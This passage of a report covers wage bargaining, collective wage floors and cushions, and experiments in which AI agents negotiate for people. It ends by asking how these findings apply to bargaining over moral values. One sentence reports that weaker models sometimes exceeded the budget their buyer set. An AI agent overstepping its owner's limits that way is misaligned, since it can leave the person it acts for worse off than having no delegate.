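The American survey had a response rate of 17.9%, and some respondents had to remember events from up to ten years earlier. Hall and Krueger also point out that they sampled workers rather than hires. Young and less educated people change jobs often and seldom bargain, so the share of all hires that involve bargaining is probably well below a third.

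### Why low-paid workers often have nothing to negotiate

A legal minimum wage can leave nothing to bargain over. NBER's *Wage Posting versus Wage Bargaining*, a summary of Hall and Krueger's research, reports that the high rate of posted pay among the least educated fits the view that a minimum-wage job is inherently posted. In the earlier Nash example, Ana produced 100, had an outside option of 40 and got 52 by bargaining alone. If the legal minimum is 60, she gets 60. An outside option of 45 would raise her Nash wage to 56, still below the minimum, so her pay would not change. A wage floor in a collective agreement can have the same effect.

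Low-paid workers who earn more than the minimum may also have little leverage if they are easy to replace. Suppose a cashier who works 1,600 hours a year asks for 1 euro more an hour because another shop has offered it. The raise would cost her employer 1,600 euros a year, while hiring and training someone else would cost 500, so the employer saves money by letting her go. If an engineer who works the same hours asks for 5 euros more an hour, the raise would cost 8,000 euros a year. But if replacing her would cost 30,000, her employer has good reason to agree.

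Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining? A Test Using Dual Jobholders*, found a difference between higher-paid and lower-paid workers in Washington State who had two jobs. When pay in the second job rose, the worker had a better alternative to the main job. Among the highest-paid quarter of workers, pay in the main job then rose too, and they were no more likely to leave it. Among lower-paid workers, pay in the main job did not rise, and more of them quit it.

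The study has the advantage of relying on what workers and employers did rather than what they remembered or said they would do. But people with two jobs are unusual, and some low-paid workers may take a second job because their main employer offers too few hours. The result still fits both surveys, in which employers bargained most with experienced, educated or scarce workers.

Equitable Growth's *New research highlights the necessity of improving wage standards and bargaining power* concludes that low-paid workers can generally raise their wages only by moving to another employer. Negotiating more skilfully would help them little, because their employer is not negotiating. Without a collective agreement, a cleaner would often have to take whatever wage the employer posts, whereas an engineer may be able to negotiate her own and so has more to lose if the union insists on a uniform rate.

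### Collective floors with individual additions

When a collective agreement sets only a wage floor, the gap between actual pay and that floor, called the wage cushion, shows how much room the agreement leaves for higher pay. Economists usually report cushions in log points, which are hundredths of a log difference. A cushion of x log points means that pay is above the floor by a fraction of e^(x/100) − 1, so 12.5 log points is 13% and 57.5 is 78%.

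Jäger and colleagues assembled data on cushions from five countries.

| Sample | Median cushion, log points | Pay above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, metal industry, North Rhine-Westphalia | 12.5 | 13% |
| Germany, metal industry, Baden-Württemberg | 17.5 | 19% |
| Portugal, all sectors | 12.5 | 13% |
| Portugal, metal industry | 27.5 | 32% |
| Norway, all sectors | 22.5 | 25% |
| Norway, metal industry | 27.5 | 32% |
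| Italy, metal industry | 37.5 | 45% |
| Spain, all sectors | 42.5 | 53% |
| Spain, metal industry | 57.5 | 78% |

In the Spanish metal industry, the wage floor is so far below typical pay that it probably has little direct effect on the typical worker. Germany's metal industry is not typical of the country. Jäger and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which 43% of German employers with a collective agreement paid more than it required, with an average cushion of only 4.4%.

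Individual bargaining produces only part of these cushions. The typical German firm said it could adjust an experienced worker's pay by 7% for reasons other than qualifications and fit, well below the median cushion in either German sample. The rest of the cushion presumably reflects company-wide policies, local agreements and extra pay for skill or experience.

A worker's cushion above the wage floor shrinks when the floor rises, unless actual pay rises with it. Suppose one worker earns 25 an hour, another earns the floor of 20, and a new agreement raises the floor to 21. A German employer can usually leave the first worker's pay at 25, so the ratio between the two falls from 1.25 to 1.19. Some agreements in Austria and Belgium require actual pay to rise by the same percentage as the floor, which would raise the first worker's pay to 26.25 and keep the ratio at 1.25. Two agreements with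 identical floors can therefore compress pay by different amounts.

### How cushions affect the spread

Dividing pay into the floor set by collective agreement and the cushion employers pay above it shows how much of the spread in pay employers add. *Collective bargaining, wage dispersion and the economic cycle* (Canal Domínguez and Rodríguez Gutiérrez, 2016) does this for Spain. It also cites a study of Portugal by Cardoso and Portugal (2005), which found that cushions tended to widen pay differences by increasing the rewards for characteristics of workers and firms. Cushions therefore partly freed employers from the limits of collective agreements. Later research on Portugal found lower floors and larger cushions in industries where firms differed more, as one would expect if negotiators set a floor that weaker firms can afford.

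The Spanish data come from large official surveys in 2002, 2006 and 2010. They record the minimum pay that each worker's agreement guaranteed and the worker's actual pay, including supplements and overtime. The table shows the variance of the log of each.

| | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements covering several firms, guaranteed minimum | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.169 |
| Agreements covering several firms, actual pay | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.222 |
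| Firm-level agreements, guaranteed minimum | 0.286 | 0.273 | 0.290 |
| Firm-level agreements, actual pay | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
| All workers, guaranteed minimum | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| All workers, actual pay | 0.308 | 0.285 | 0.246 |

Among all workers in 2002, the variance of actual pay was about 50% higher than the variance of the minimums. A researcher who looked only at the text of Spanish agreements would therefore have greatly overestimated how equal pay was. Nobody knows how much pay would have varied without any minimums, so we can't tell from these figures what share of that variation the cushions restored.

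Most of this widening occurred under agreements that covered several firms, where the variance of actual pay was 66% higher than that of the minimums. Under firm-level agreements it was only 6% higher in 2002, and by 2010 actual pay varied less than the minimums did. This was despite firm-level agreements having larger cushions on average. These agreements already set very different minimums for different workers, perhaps because their negotiators knew what each firm could afford and which staff it needed most.

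Under agreements covering several firms, minimums had a variance of 0.174 in 2002 and cushions had a variance of 0.18. If the two had been unrelated, the variance of actual pay would have been their sum, 0.354. It was only 0.288, so workers with lower minimums must have tended to get larger cushions in percentage terms. Canal Domínguez and Rodríguez Gutiérrez report a strong positive correlation between minimums and cushions, but that cannot be true of individual workers if these variances are right. Much of the spread that cushions added was probably between people whose agreements guaranteed them similar pay.

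The financial crisis cut the average cushion under agreements covering several firms from 40 log points in 2006 to 34 in 2010, and raised the share of workers without one from 16% to 20%. The largest cushions shrank most. The guaranteed minimums varied about as much as before, so the fall in the variance of actual pay came mainly from what employers added to them. These individual additions seem to depend much more on the state of the labour market than collectively agreed minimums do.

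Part of the apparent fall in wage inequality came from job losses. Spanish unemployment rose from 8.3% to 20.1% between 2006 and 2010, and it rose particularly sharply among young and less educated people. Many of those who lost their jobs would have been among the lowest paid, and they dropped out of wage surveys. Household income inequality grew during the crisis even as pay became more equal among people who still had work.

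## Bargaining experiments with people and AI agents

Unlike surveys, experiments let researchers fix the sum at stake, set each person's outside option and decide at random who gets the better negotiator.

### Joint and separate bargaining by people

Berninghaus, Güth and Keser (1999), in *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, tested whether two parties gain by bargaining together, using 144 students at the University of Karlsruhe. A stronger and a weaker partner could each bargain separately with a third player over 97 points, or bargain jointly over 194. If they bargained jointly, they had to split whatever they won equally. The third player was like an employer facing two groups of workers.

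Each side stated a demand and a bottom line. If the two demands added up to no more than the available points, both sides got their demands. If the demands exceeded the available points but the bottom lines did not, both got their bottom lines. Otherwise the talks failed. The stronger partner then received 24 points and the weaker one nothing, while a joint team received 36. The third player received 11 for each failed separate negotiation and 22 for a failed joint one.

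The Nash formula with equal bargaining power gives the weaker partner 43 points and the stronger partner 55 if they bargain separately, or 52 each if they bargain jointly. The pair's total rises from 98 to 104 only because the rules gave them 12 more points after a failed joint negotiation than after two failed separate ones. The stronger partner should still refuse to join, since joining would mean 3 fewer points.

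The students played 20 rounds with changing partners, and two partners bargained jointly only if both voted for it. Weaker partners voted for joint bargaining 77% of the time and stronger ones 51%, so 40% of the bargaining was joint. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that many stronger partners gave up a small advantage because they disliked how much more the third player earned.

| Average points | Predicted, separate | Predicted, joint | Actual, separate | Actual, joint |
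|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker partner | 43 | 52 | 41.0 | 42.1 |
| Stronger partner | 55 | 52 | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Third player | 96 | 90 | 84.6 | 69.8 |
| Total | 194 | 194 | 170.1 | 153.9 |

Joining closed the gap between the partners only because the rules required an equal split, and it brought them no extra money. The weaker partner gained 1 point and the stronger one lost 2.4. Neither change was statistically significant, although the stronger partner's loss came very close. The third player lost almost 15 points, more than twice the predicted 6.

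Much of this is explained by joint negotiations breaking down more often (23% of the time) than separate ones (12%). The averages imply that each partner got about 49 points when joint talks succeeded and about 47 when separate talks did, but the additional failures cancelled out that gain.

Selection probably caused some of these failures. All students stated in advance what they would do in both separate and joint talks. Stronger partners who voted to join demanded 57 points per person in joint talks, while those who voted against joining demanded 47. So when a team formed, the third player tended to face tougher bargainers. The published version, *Unity suggests strength* (2003), also attributes the more frequent conflicts to the team's higher ambitions. Researchers would have to assign people to joint bargaining at random to find out whether joining itself makes them more demanding.

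Separate bargaining also produced much more equal outcomes than the theory predicts. The partners' outside options should have put them 12 points apart, but the gap was only 3.5 because demands and bottom lines stayed close to half of the 97 points. *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth, Lechler and colleagues, 2002) reports a companion experiment with only two possible contracts, in which participants also reacted to the strategic situation, but not as the Nash formula predicts. When people bargain in person, a habit of splitting evenly may therefore narrow the spread of outcomes even without a union.

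This sense of fairness does not always extend to weaker members of the same group. In an experiment by Kocher, Poulsen and Zizzo (*Social preferences, accountability, and wage bargaining*), highly productive workers ignored the jobs of less productive ones when they proposed a wage for everyone, whether only union members or all workers set the wage. Participants showed more concern for others when they decided the allocation individually instead of voting on it, which Kocher and colleagues interpret as an effect of accountability. The result fits the median-voter theory of unions better than the theory that members share egalitarian convictions.

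Experiments that divide a fixed number of points also leave out how pay affects effort. In *Strike, coordination, and dismissal in uniform wage settings*, Gose and Sadrieh (2013) let one employer pay 12 employees, who then chose how hard to work. Wages, effort and total earnings were high when the employer could pay each person differently and the employees could not act collectively. Unequal pay may therefore harm a group less than fixed-sum experiments suggest.

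### The same AI agent with different instructions

If people earn different amounts partly because some negotiate better, giving everyone the same AI negotiator should narrow the differences. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one prompt instructing an AI agent to buy the car and another instructing an agent to sell it.

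The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between was better for both than no deal, so they had $4,000 to divide. At a price of $19,000, for example, the buyer gained $3,000 and the seller $1,000. Participants earned a bonus based on the average gain of their two agents, and they could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their prompts. Everyone therefore had the same goal, and differences in taste or willingness to take risks should not have affected the results. Other participants negotiated the same deal in person, without agents.

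Using the same AI model did not make outcomes more equal. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes outcomes as "if anything" more dispersed than when people bargained directly. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that the variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher among the agents of 299 participants than among 304 people who bargained for themselves, which makes the standard deviation about 8% higher. eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, so its summary warrants some caution. Imas's own slides describe the differences among humans only as "similar, if not smaller". The experiment is good evidence that delegation did not narrow outcomes, and weaker evidence that it widened them.

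One reason may be that agents agreed to even splits less often than people did. In eLLMo, about 35% of deals between people divided the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. Using agents may have removed some differences in skill, but also a norm that had kept outcomes close together.

*Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), notes from a talk by Imas, reports that the identity of the person who wrote the prompt accounted for 73% of the variation. Measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained 17%, and differences in the text of the prompts explained 63%. These percentages overlap, so they cannot be added. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and regard it as a possible new source of inequality.

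Delegation also changed who did well. When people negotiated directly, women did worse than men as sellers, but eLLMo reports that women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about the sex of the people who wrote their instructions, so the difference must have come from the instructions themselves. A personal delegate could therefore remove or reverse a gap between men and women, like the one that opened among Wisconsin teachers, without reducing the overall spread of outcomes.

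Every participant in the experiment had the same objective, whereas real people's objectives differ. According to Bronevetsky's notes, differences in outcomes could become much larger if people's preferences were very different. Bronevetsky also suggests that agents trained specifically to negotiate might respond less to a prompt's wording and more to its main aims, which would reduce the advantage of writing it well.

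### A stronger model for some

Outcomes can also differ because some people have a better AI model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with 69 of its employees in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold the employees' belongings. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what price and in what negotiating style. The agents then made deals without consulting anyone.

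Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real only after completing a survey about all four.

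For the same item, an Opus agent obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the mean price of $20.05 and the median of $12.00. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so the better prices would be worth about $14 per person, on a budget of $100. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person.

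The price estimates come only from items that sold, and the agents chose which deals to pursue. Anthropic notes that the figures could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. But finding them is part of a delegate's job, so its owner would still benefit.

People with the weaker model mostly did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers who learn what their colleagues earn can at least compare pay, but someone selling through an agent has no obvious way to discover that a better agent would have got a higher price. In this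 experiment, one bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one.

### Capability and the choice of provider

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that models of unequal ability reach unequal deals. Nine models negotiated over the prices of electronic devices, vehicles and property. They were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The newest of these date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

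When DeepSeek-R1 bargained against weaker models, weak buyers paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer, and weak sellers received about 9.5% less than it did as a seller. The seller's profit would fall by more than 9.5%. For example, a dealer who pays 80 for an item makes 20 by selling it for 100, but only 10.5 if a weaker agent sells it for 90.5. These percentages come from just 39 negotiations, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they probably depend mostly on the property deals.

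Some weak models also broke their instructions. The smaller Qwen2.5 model exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that overspends could leave its owner worse off than having no delegate. On the other hand, the agents generally bargained less hard for buyers with large budgets and got them smaller discounts. If richer people gave their agents larger budgets, this would narrow the differences between rich and poor buyers, at the richer buyers' expense.

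Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested more recent models, although newer ones have replaced these too. In 9,840 simulated negotiations, a buyer and a seller agreed on how many goods to trade and how much to pay. Only the buyer knew how high demand would be, so a bad contract could waste some of the possible profit as well as divide it unevenly. More capable models created more value and made fewer serious mistakes.

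| Capability | Models | Share of the possible joint profit achieved | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Highest | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Which side got the larger share depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable the model was. When the same model acted for both sides, buyers got 40% of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was highly capable, but it got only 27% of the profit when it sold to the best models from the other two companies. In such pairings, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

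This does not contradict Project Deal, which compared two models from one company. Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models got the larger share in either role. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share was 37.9% when the buyer was GPT-5.2 and 35.2% when it was GPT-5-mini. Swapping the two models' roles shifted the division by about 17 percentage points, which implies that a weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer. Zhu and colleagues found the same asymmetry, but in Project Deal the effects on buyers and sellers were nearly equal.

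These results describe how a buyer and a seller divide a gain. Wage spread is the difference in pay between people on the same side, such as Ana, Ben and Carla, who all sell their work to one employer. If only Ana used Qwen3-Max as a seller, she might fall further behind. If all three used it, they might all do badly without any new gap opening between them. Giving workers the same model can therefore reduce the spread of their pay and still be a poor choice for all of them.

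### Why instructions mattered in one experiment but not the other

Instructions explained most of the variation in the Toyota experiment, and Imas and colleagues found that changing the model made little difference. In Project Deal, the model mattered, but an instruction to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. The experiments differed in at least three ways that could explain the conflicting results.

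The people in the Toyota experiment wrote their own prompts, practised with them and earned more if the prompts worked well. Anthropic's employees answered questions from Claude, and Anthropic turned their answers into prompts. Machine fluency could hardly matter there because the employees didn't have to write prompts. This process probably removed many of the differences that arise when some people write clear, detailed strategies and others write a sentence or two.

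Anthropic also tested a much narrower question than Imas and colleagues, who measured the combined effect of all differences between prompts. It compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who had not. Aggression may simply be a poor strategy. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a large tournament between AI agents in which aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but were more likely to end up without a deal, and warmer agents tended to get better outcomes. According to Liang and Xu, the tournament's organisers ran 182,812 negotiations with prompts from 286 people and found that prompt strategy was a central influence on results.

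Project Deal was also too small to rule out an effect of aggressive instructions. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, with a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so the true effect could be a saving as large as the $2.45 that buyers gained from the stronger model. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and Anthropic found no significant effect after accounting for this. That adjustment is right if those sellers had better belongings, but it removes part of the effect of their instructions if they named higher prices for similar ones.

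A later experiment makes it less likely that the result was only due to the small sample. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent Claude agents to trade books for them. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But Anthropic chose these instructions, so the experiment did not test how much people differ in their ability to write them.

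Liang and Xu found a much larger effect when they changed an instruction that directly affected bargaining strength, which told each agent how quickly a deal lost value to its side with every round of talks. An agent that loses 10% per round can hold out longer than one that loses 60%. The factors the researchers deliberately changed caused some of the variation in how the two sides divided the profit, and these settings explained 90% of that part. A person could set an agent to be more patient than they are without giving anything up. However, both agents in the main tests knew both settings and had no reason to doubt them. In a real negotiation, the other side might not believe that an agent was willing to wait.

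These experiments suggest that personal delegates would equalise bargaining skill only if people had similar models and did not have to write the important instructions themselves. Even then, an agent could misunderstand what its owner wants. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people's tastes, rather than because they traded badly. People who find it easier to explain what they want could therefore do better even if every agent negotiated equally well.

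### One agent for a whole group

In all these experiments with AI, each agent acted for one person or one side of a sale. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer to group bargaining, because 243 people bargained in groups of three, but each had their own AI help. The groups' total gains were highest when the AI acted as a delegate instead of only giving advice. A Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations, reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), also studied bargaining between two agents. No study has yet compared the spread of outcomes under personal delegates with the spread under one group delegate.

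Simply comparing the two would not show why outcomes differed. For Ana, Ben and Carla, equal bargaining power narrowed pay even without a union, and the union's effect depended on its sharing rule. A useful experiment would therefore randomly assign similar groups to at least three arrangements. In the first, members would write instructions for their own agents. In the second, each member would have a separate agent with the same model and standard instructions. In the third, one agent would bargain for everyone.

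If outcomes were as equal with the standardised personal agents as with the group agent, equal negotiating skill could explain the compression. The experiment would also have to let the members or the group agent choose the sharing rule. The Karlsruhe students had to split their joint winnings equally, so their experiment could show how much the third player lost because of joint bargaining, but not how a group would choose to divide its winnings.

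## Which wage effects carry over to AI delegates bargaining over values

AI systems have only begun to bargain over values. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained language models on 25 pairs of conflicting values, drawn from a set that included speed above all else, loyalty to proven methods and the lowest possible cost. A judge model decided whether the two agents had agreed to the same plan, but agreement does not show how well the plan served each value. Nobody has yet compared how evenly personal and group delegates would serve people's values, so any conclusion on that point is an inference from the wage evidence and worked examples.

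### Deals between people with different values

People who disagree about morality can sometimes make a deal that both regard as an improvement. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets much more of what they care about.

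People with directly opposed views can still make a deal. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. Ord shows that the deal can work even if each thinks their own side campaigns twice as effectively. Each then values the two opposed donations together as much as a single $500 donation to their own side. Both should accept the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

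Ord compares every possible deal with a default, which is what would happen without a trade. The default plays the same role as the outside option in wage bargaining, and Ord calls the improvement on it the "moral surplus". If no option beats the default for both sides, they can sometimes create one. Two people who would otherwise spend Sunday on separate projects could toss a coin and both work on the winner's. Or they could both work on one person's project, and that person could redirect some donations to the other's favourite charity.

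*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, applies the idea to whole value systems. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the others, and both would get nearly everything they want. The essay *Stratified Utopia* similarly proposes giving each kind of resource to the value system under which it matters most.

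Compromise is harder when both sides want as much as possible of different things and care about the same resources. They could look for a hybrid, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. But Forethought's later essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that for two such parties with equal resources, even a perfect hybrid would only double what each gets. Similar values can also make trade harder. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but follow different gods. Each has more to gain from a deal with an environmentalist than from one with the other worshipper, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Members of a value community may therefore agree on a general aim and still have little to offer each other.

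Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that the result of any such bargain depends on how much power each side has and what would happen without an agreement. The Nash wage depends on the same two things, which is the main reason to expect anything from wage bargaining to carry over.

### Measuring who does better

Economists can compare workers' pay because money is a common unit, but values have no common unit. Ord points out that even if we could calculate, under every moral theory, by what percentage a trade had improved the world, we wouldn't know how to average the percentages, because it is unclear how much weight to give each theory and whether 10% of one theory's total equals 10% of another's. Many theories don't allow for such numbers at all. Comparisons are probably easier within a value community, whose members at least share an idea of what counts as success.

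We could plausibly measure how well someone has done by the resources they won, the share of their best possible outcome they achieved, or their gain over the outside option. These measures can give completely different results.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla belong to a community that wants to restore wildlife habitat. Ana cares about a wetland, Ben about a forest and Carla about a meadow. Each site covers 100 hectares, and the law already protects 40 hectares of the wetland, 50 of the forest and 70 of the meadow. The rest is derelict, and nobody may use it until the community and a housing charity agree how much to restore and how much to build on. With the same bargaining powers as in the wage example, personal delegates win 52, 70 and 88 hectares. A group delegate wins 230 in total and can give each member 76.7.

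The three also want different amounts of land. Ana would be fully satisfied with 100 hectares of wetland, but Ben wants 200 hectares of forest across the region and Carla wants 400 of meadow. The table shows the best result among the three divided by the worst, so 1.00 means complete equality.

| Arrangement | Hectares won | Share of best possible outcome | Gain over outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
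| Personal delegates of unequal skill | 1.69 | 2.36 | 1.67 |
| Personal delegates, all with a power of 0.5 | 1.21 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| Group delegate, equal hectares | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| Group delegate, equal gains | 1.47 | 2.71 | 1.00 |
| Group delegate, same percentage rise | 1.69 | 2.36 | 1.57 |

The uniform deal is equal in hectares but the most unequal of the five by both other measures. Ana gets 77% of what she wants and Carla gets 19%. Ana also gains 36.7 hectares over her outside option, while Carla gains 6.7. So the claim that group delegates compress outcomes is ambiguous without a stated measure.

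None of the three measures is right for every purpose. Resources are the closest equivalent of pay and the easiest to observe. Gains over the outside option best predict who will want to leave a group. The share of the best possible outcome treats modest and ambitious values more evenly. By this measure, the division of the galaxies is nearly equal, even though one side gets almost all of them. But the share is undefined for a value without an upper limit, and using it would reward people for understating their ambitions.

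Forethought suggests another way to measure gains from trade, by how many extra resources a party would have needed to do equally well without the deal. This puts every gain in the same unit, but it does not show whether an extra hectare matters as much to Carla as to Ana.

### Separate aims and shared aims

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, distinguishes consumption tastes from moral tastes. Pay mostly serves the first kind, since Ana's wage buys nothing for Carla. Values can involve either kind. If each member cares only about one habitat, hectares behave like wages, which suggests that compression carries over. But if all three care about the total amount of habitat, each gets 210 hectares with personal delegates and 230 with the group delegate, so there is no spread to compress and only the group's total matters.

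Most communities are probably somewhere in between. Suppose each member values a hectare of someone else's habitat at a fixed fraction of a hectare of their own. The table converts each result into hectares of the member's own habitat.

| Value of others' habitat, relative to own | Ana, personal delegates | Carla, personal delegates | Carla's result ÷ Ana's | Each member, uniform group deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
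| 0 | 52 | 88 | 1.69 | 76.7 |
| 0.25 | 91.5 | 118.5 | 1.30 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 149 | 1.14 | 153.3 |
| 1 | 210 | 210 | 1.00 | 230 |

Even a fairly weak concern for each other's habitats removes much of the spread before any group forms. It also changes who loses from equality. Carla prefers the uniform group deal to personal delegates for everyone once she values the others' habitats at more than about 36% of her own. The group deal adds 20 hectares in total, so the others gain 31.3 while she gives up 11.3. In the wage example, nothing offset her loss. This result depends on the group winning more in total. If it won only 210 hectares, she would lose whenever she valued the others' habitats less than her own.

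Shared aims create a different problem. A public good is something everyone can benefit from whether or not they paid for it. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. In its example, a million people each value money spent on a private project a thousand times as much as the same amount spent on a cause they all care about. Acting alone, each of them funds the private project. If they all funded the shared cause instead, each would get a million times as much spending on something worth a thousandth as much to them, a thousandfold gain. But each would do slightly better still by funding their private project while the others paid for the shared cause.

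A voluntary agreement may not solve this. If the deal requires everyone to sign, one refusal ends it. If it requires only 90%, each person can hope that enough others will sign. People could also alter their own values in advance so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours taxation but considers voluntary methods worth further research.

Unions have the same free-rider problem, because they cannot easily exclude non-members from what they win. In France, for instance, most workers covered by collective agreements do not belong to a union. This suggests that a community with a truly shared aim needs a group delegate mainly to make members contribute, rather than to make them more equal.

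### Which mechanisms carry over

Whether a wage mechanism also applies to bargaining over values usually depends on whether members have separate aims or one shared aim. All entries in the table are inferences.

| Mechanism | Separate aims | One shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling of skill | Holds | May raise the total, but has no spread to narrow |
| Pooling of outside options | Holds if members have few absolute demands | Holds if members have few absolute demands |
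| Sharing rule | Holds if the group can shift gains between members | Fails |
| Median member's influence | Holds if members disagree on a single scale | Affects what the group gives up, not the spread |
| Standard rate | Holds if members offer the other side the same thing | Largely unnecessary |
| Exit by the strongest | Holds, probably more strongly than for wages | Fails, but free-riding takes its place |
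| Gap between organised and unorganised people | Holds, and may be larger | Disappears for outsiders who share the aim |
| Spillovers | Hold, but can help or harm outsiders | Hold fully for outsiders who share the aim |

#### Pooling

A group delegate gives every member the same negotiator. This should make results more equal, since stronger models won better prices in Project Deal and differences between people's instructions strongly affected results in the Toyota experiment. But personal delegates with the same model and standard instructions should also make results more equal, so pooled skill is an argument for equal delegates, whether group or personal.

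Pooling outside options is less certain to work. *PieArena* (2026), a study that ranks AI negotiators, defines a mutually beneficial deal as one that gives each party strictly more than its best alternative. It assigns a value of minus infinity to anything a party would refuse under all circumstances. Such absolute limits are probably rare in pay bargaining, but many moral views include them.

Suppose Ben believes that nobody should ever build on any part of the forest. With personal delegates, his talks might fail and leave him with 50 hectares, while Ana and Carla still get 52 and 88. A group delegate would have to secure all 100 hectares of forest. Even if it still won 230 in total, the other two would share only 130, less than the 140 they could have got without him. If the group's talks failed, all three would get only their outside options.

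Joint negotiations in the Karlsruhe experiment broke down almost twice as often as separate ones, which gives some support to this concern. The students were dividing points and had no moral objections to any division, so the risk could well be greater when delegates bargain over values.

#### The sharing rule

A union can take a euro from Carla's rise and give it to Ana, but habitat is harder to transfer. If the charity finds wetland twice as useful as meadow for housing, Carla may have to give up 2 hectares for Ana to gain 1. The sharing rule can still narrow the spread of outcomes, but doing so then reduces the group's total.

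Some things cannot be transferred between members at all. If three members each want to save a different sacred site and the group can save only one, it could draw lots, much as Ord's two friends toss a coin. Each member has an equal chance beforehand, but one gets everything and the other two get nothing. Wage studies measure what people actually earn, so by their standard the result would count as very unequal.

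The wage evidence also gives no reason to assume that a group delegate would choose equality where it could. In most countries that Jäger and colleagues studied, coverage removed only a small part of predicted pay gaps. This suggests that most groups would narrow the gaps in outcomes somewhat but stop far short of 76.7 hectares each.

#### The median member

The clearest evidence that the median member shapes what a union asks for comes from Pennsylvania, where teachers' contracts rewarded seniority more in districts with more experienced staff. The median voter theory suits pay scales because members' preferences can be ordered from flatter to steeper. It could also suit a value community deciding how much money to give up for habitat.

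It fails when three members want three different things. Suppose the group votes on how to divide its 230 hectares. Ana and Ben could take 80 each and leave Carla with her outside option of 70. Carla could then offer Ana 85 and keep 95, leaving Ben with 50, which both women prefer. Ben could reply by offering Carla 100 and keeping 90, leaving Ana with 40. There is no median member to keep the result stable, and two members can always outvote the third, so the result depends on who controls the order of the votes or on when the voting stops.

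A majority can also use the mandate against a minority without gaining much. Forethought notes that most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and the majority does not. When a union majority takes money from the best-paid members, it benefits from that money. But a value community might instruct its delegate to trade away something a few members value highly simply because nobody else cares about it.

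#### The standard rate

The best wage evidence for a standard rate comes from Lower Saxony, where sectoral agreements were associated with smaller pay differences between plants. A standard rate can prevent undercutting over values only if members offer the other side something interchangeable, such as votes. If Ana would trade her vote for 5 hectares and Ben wants 20 for his, the charity will go to Ana first. An agreed minimum would keep her from undercutting him.

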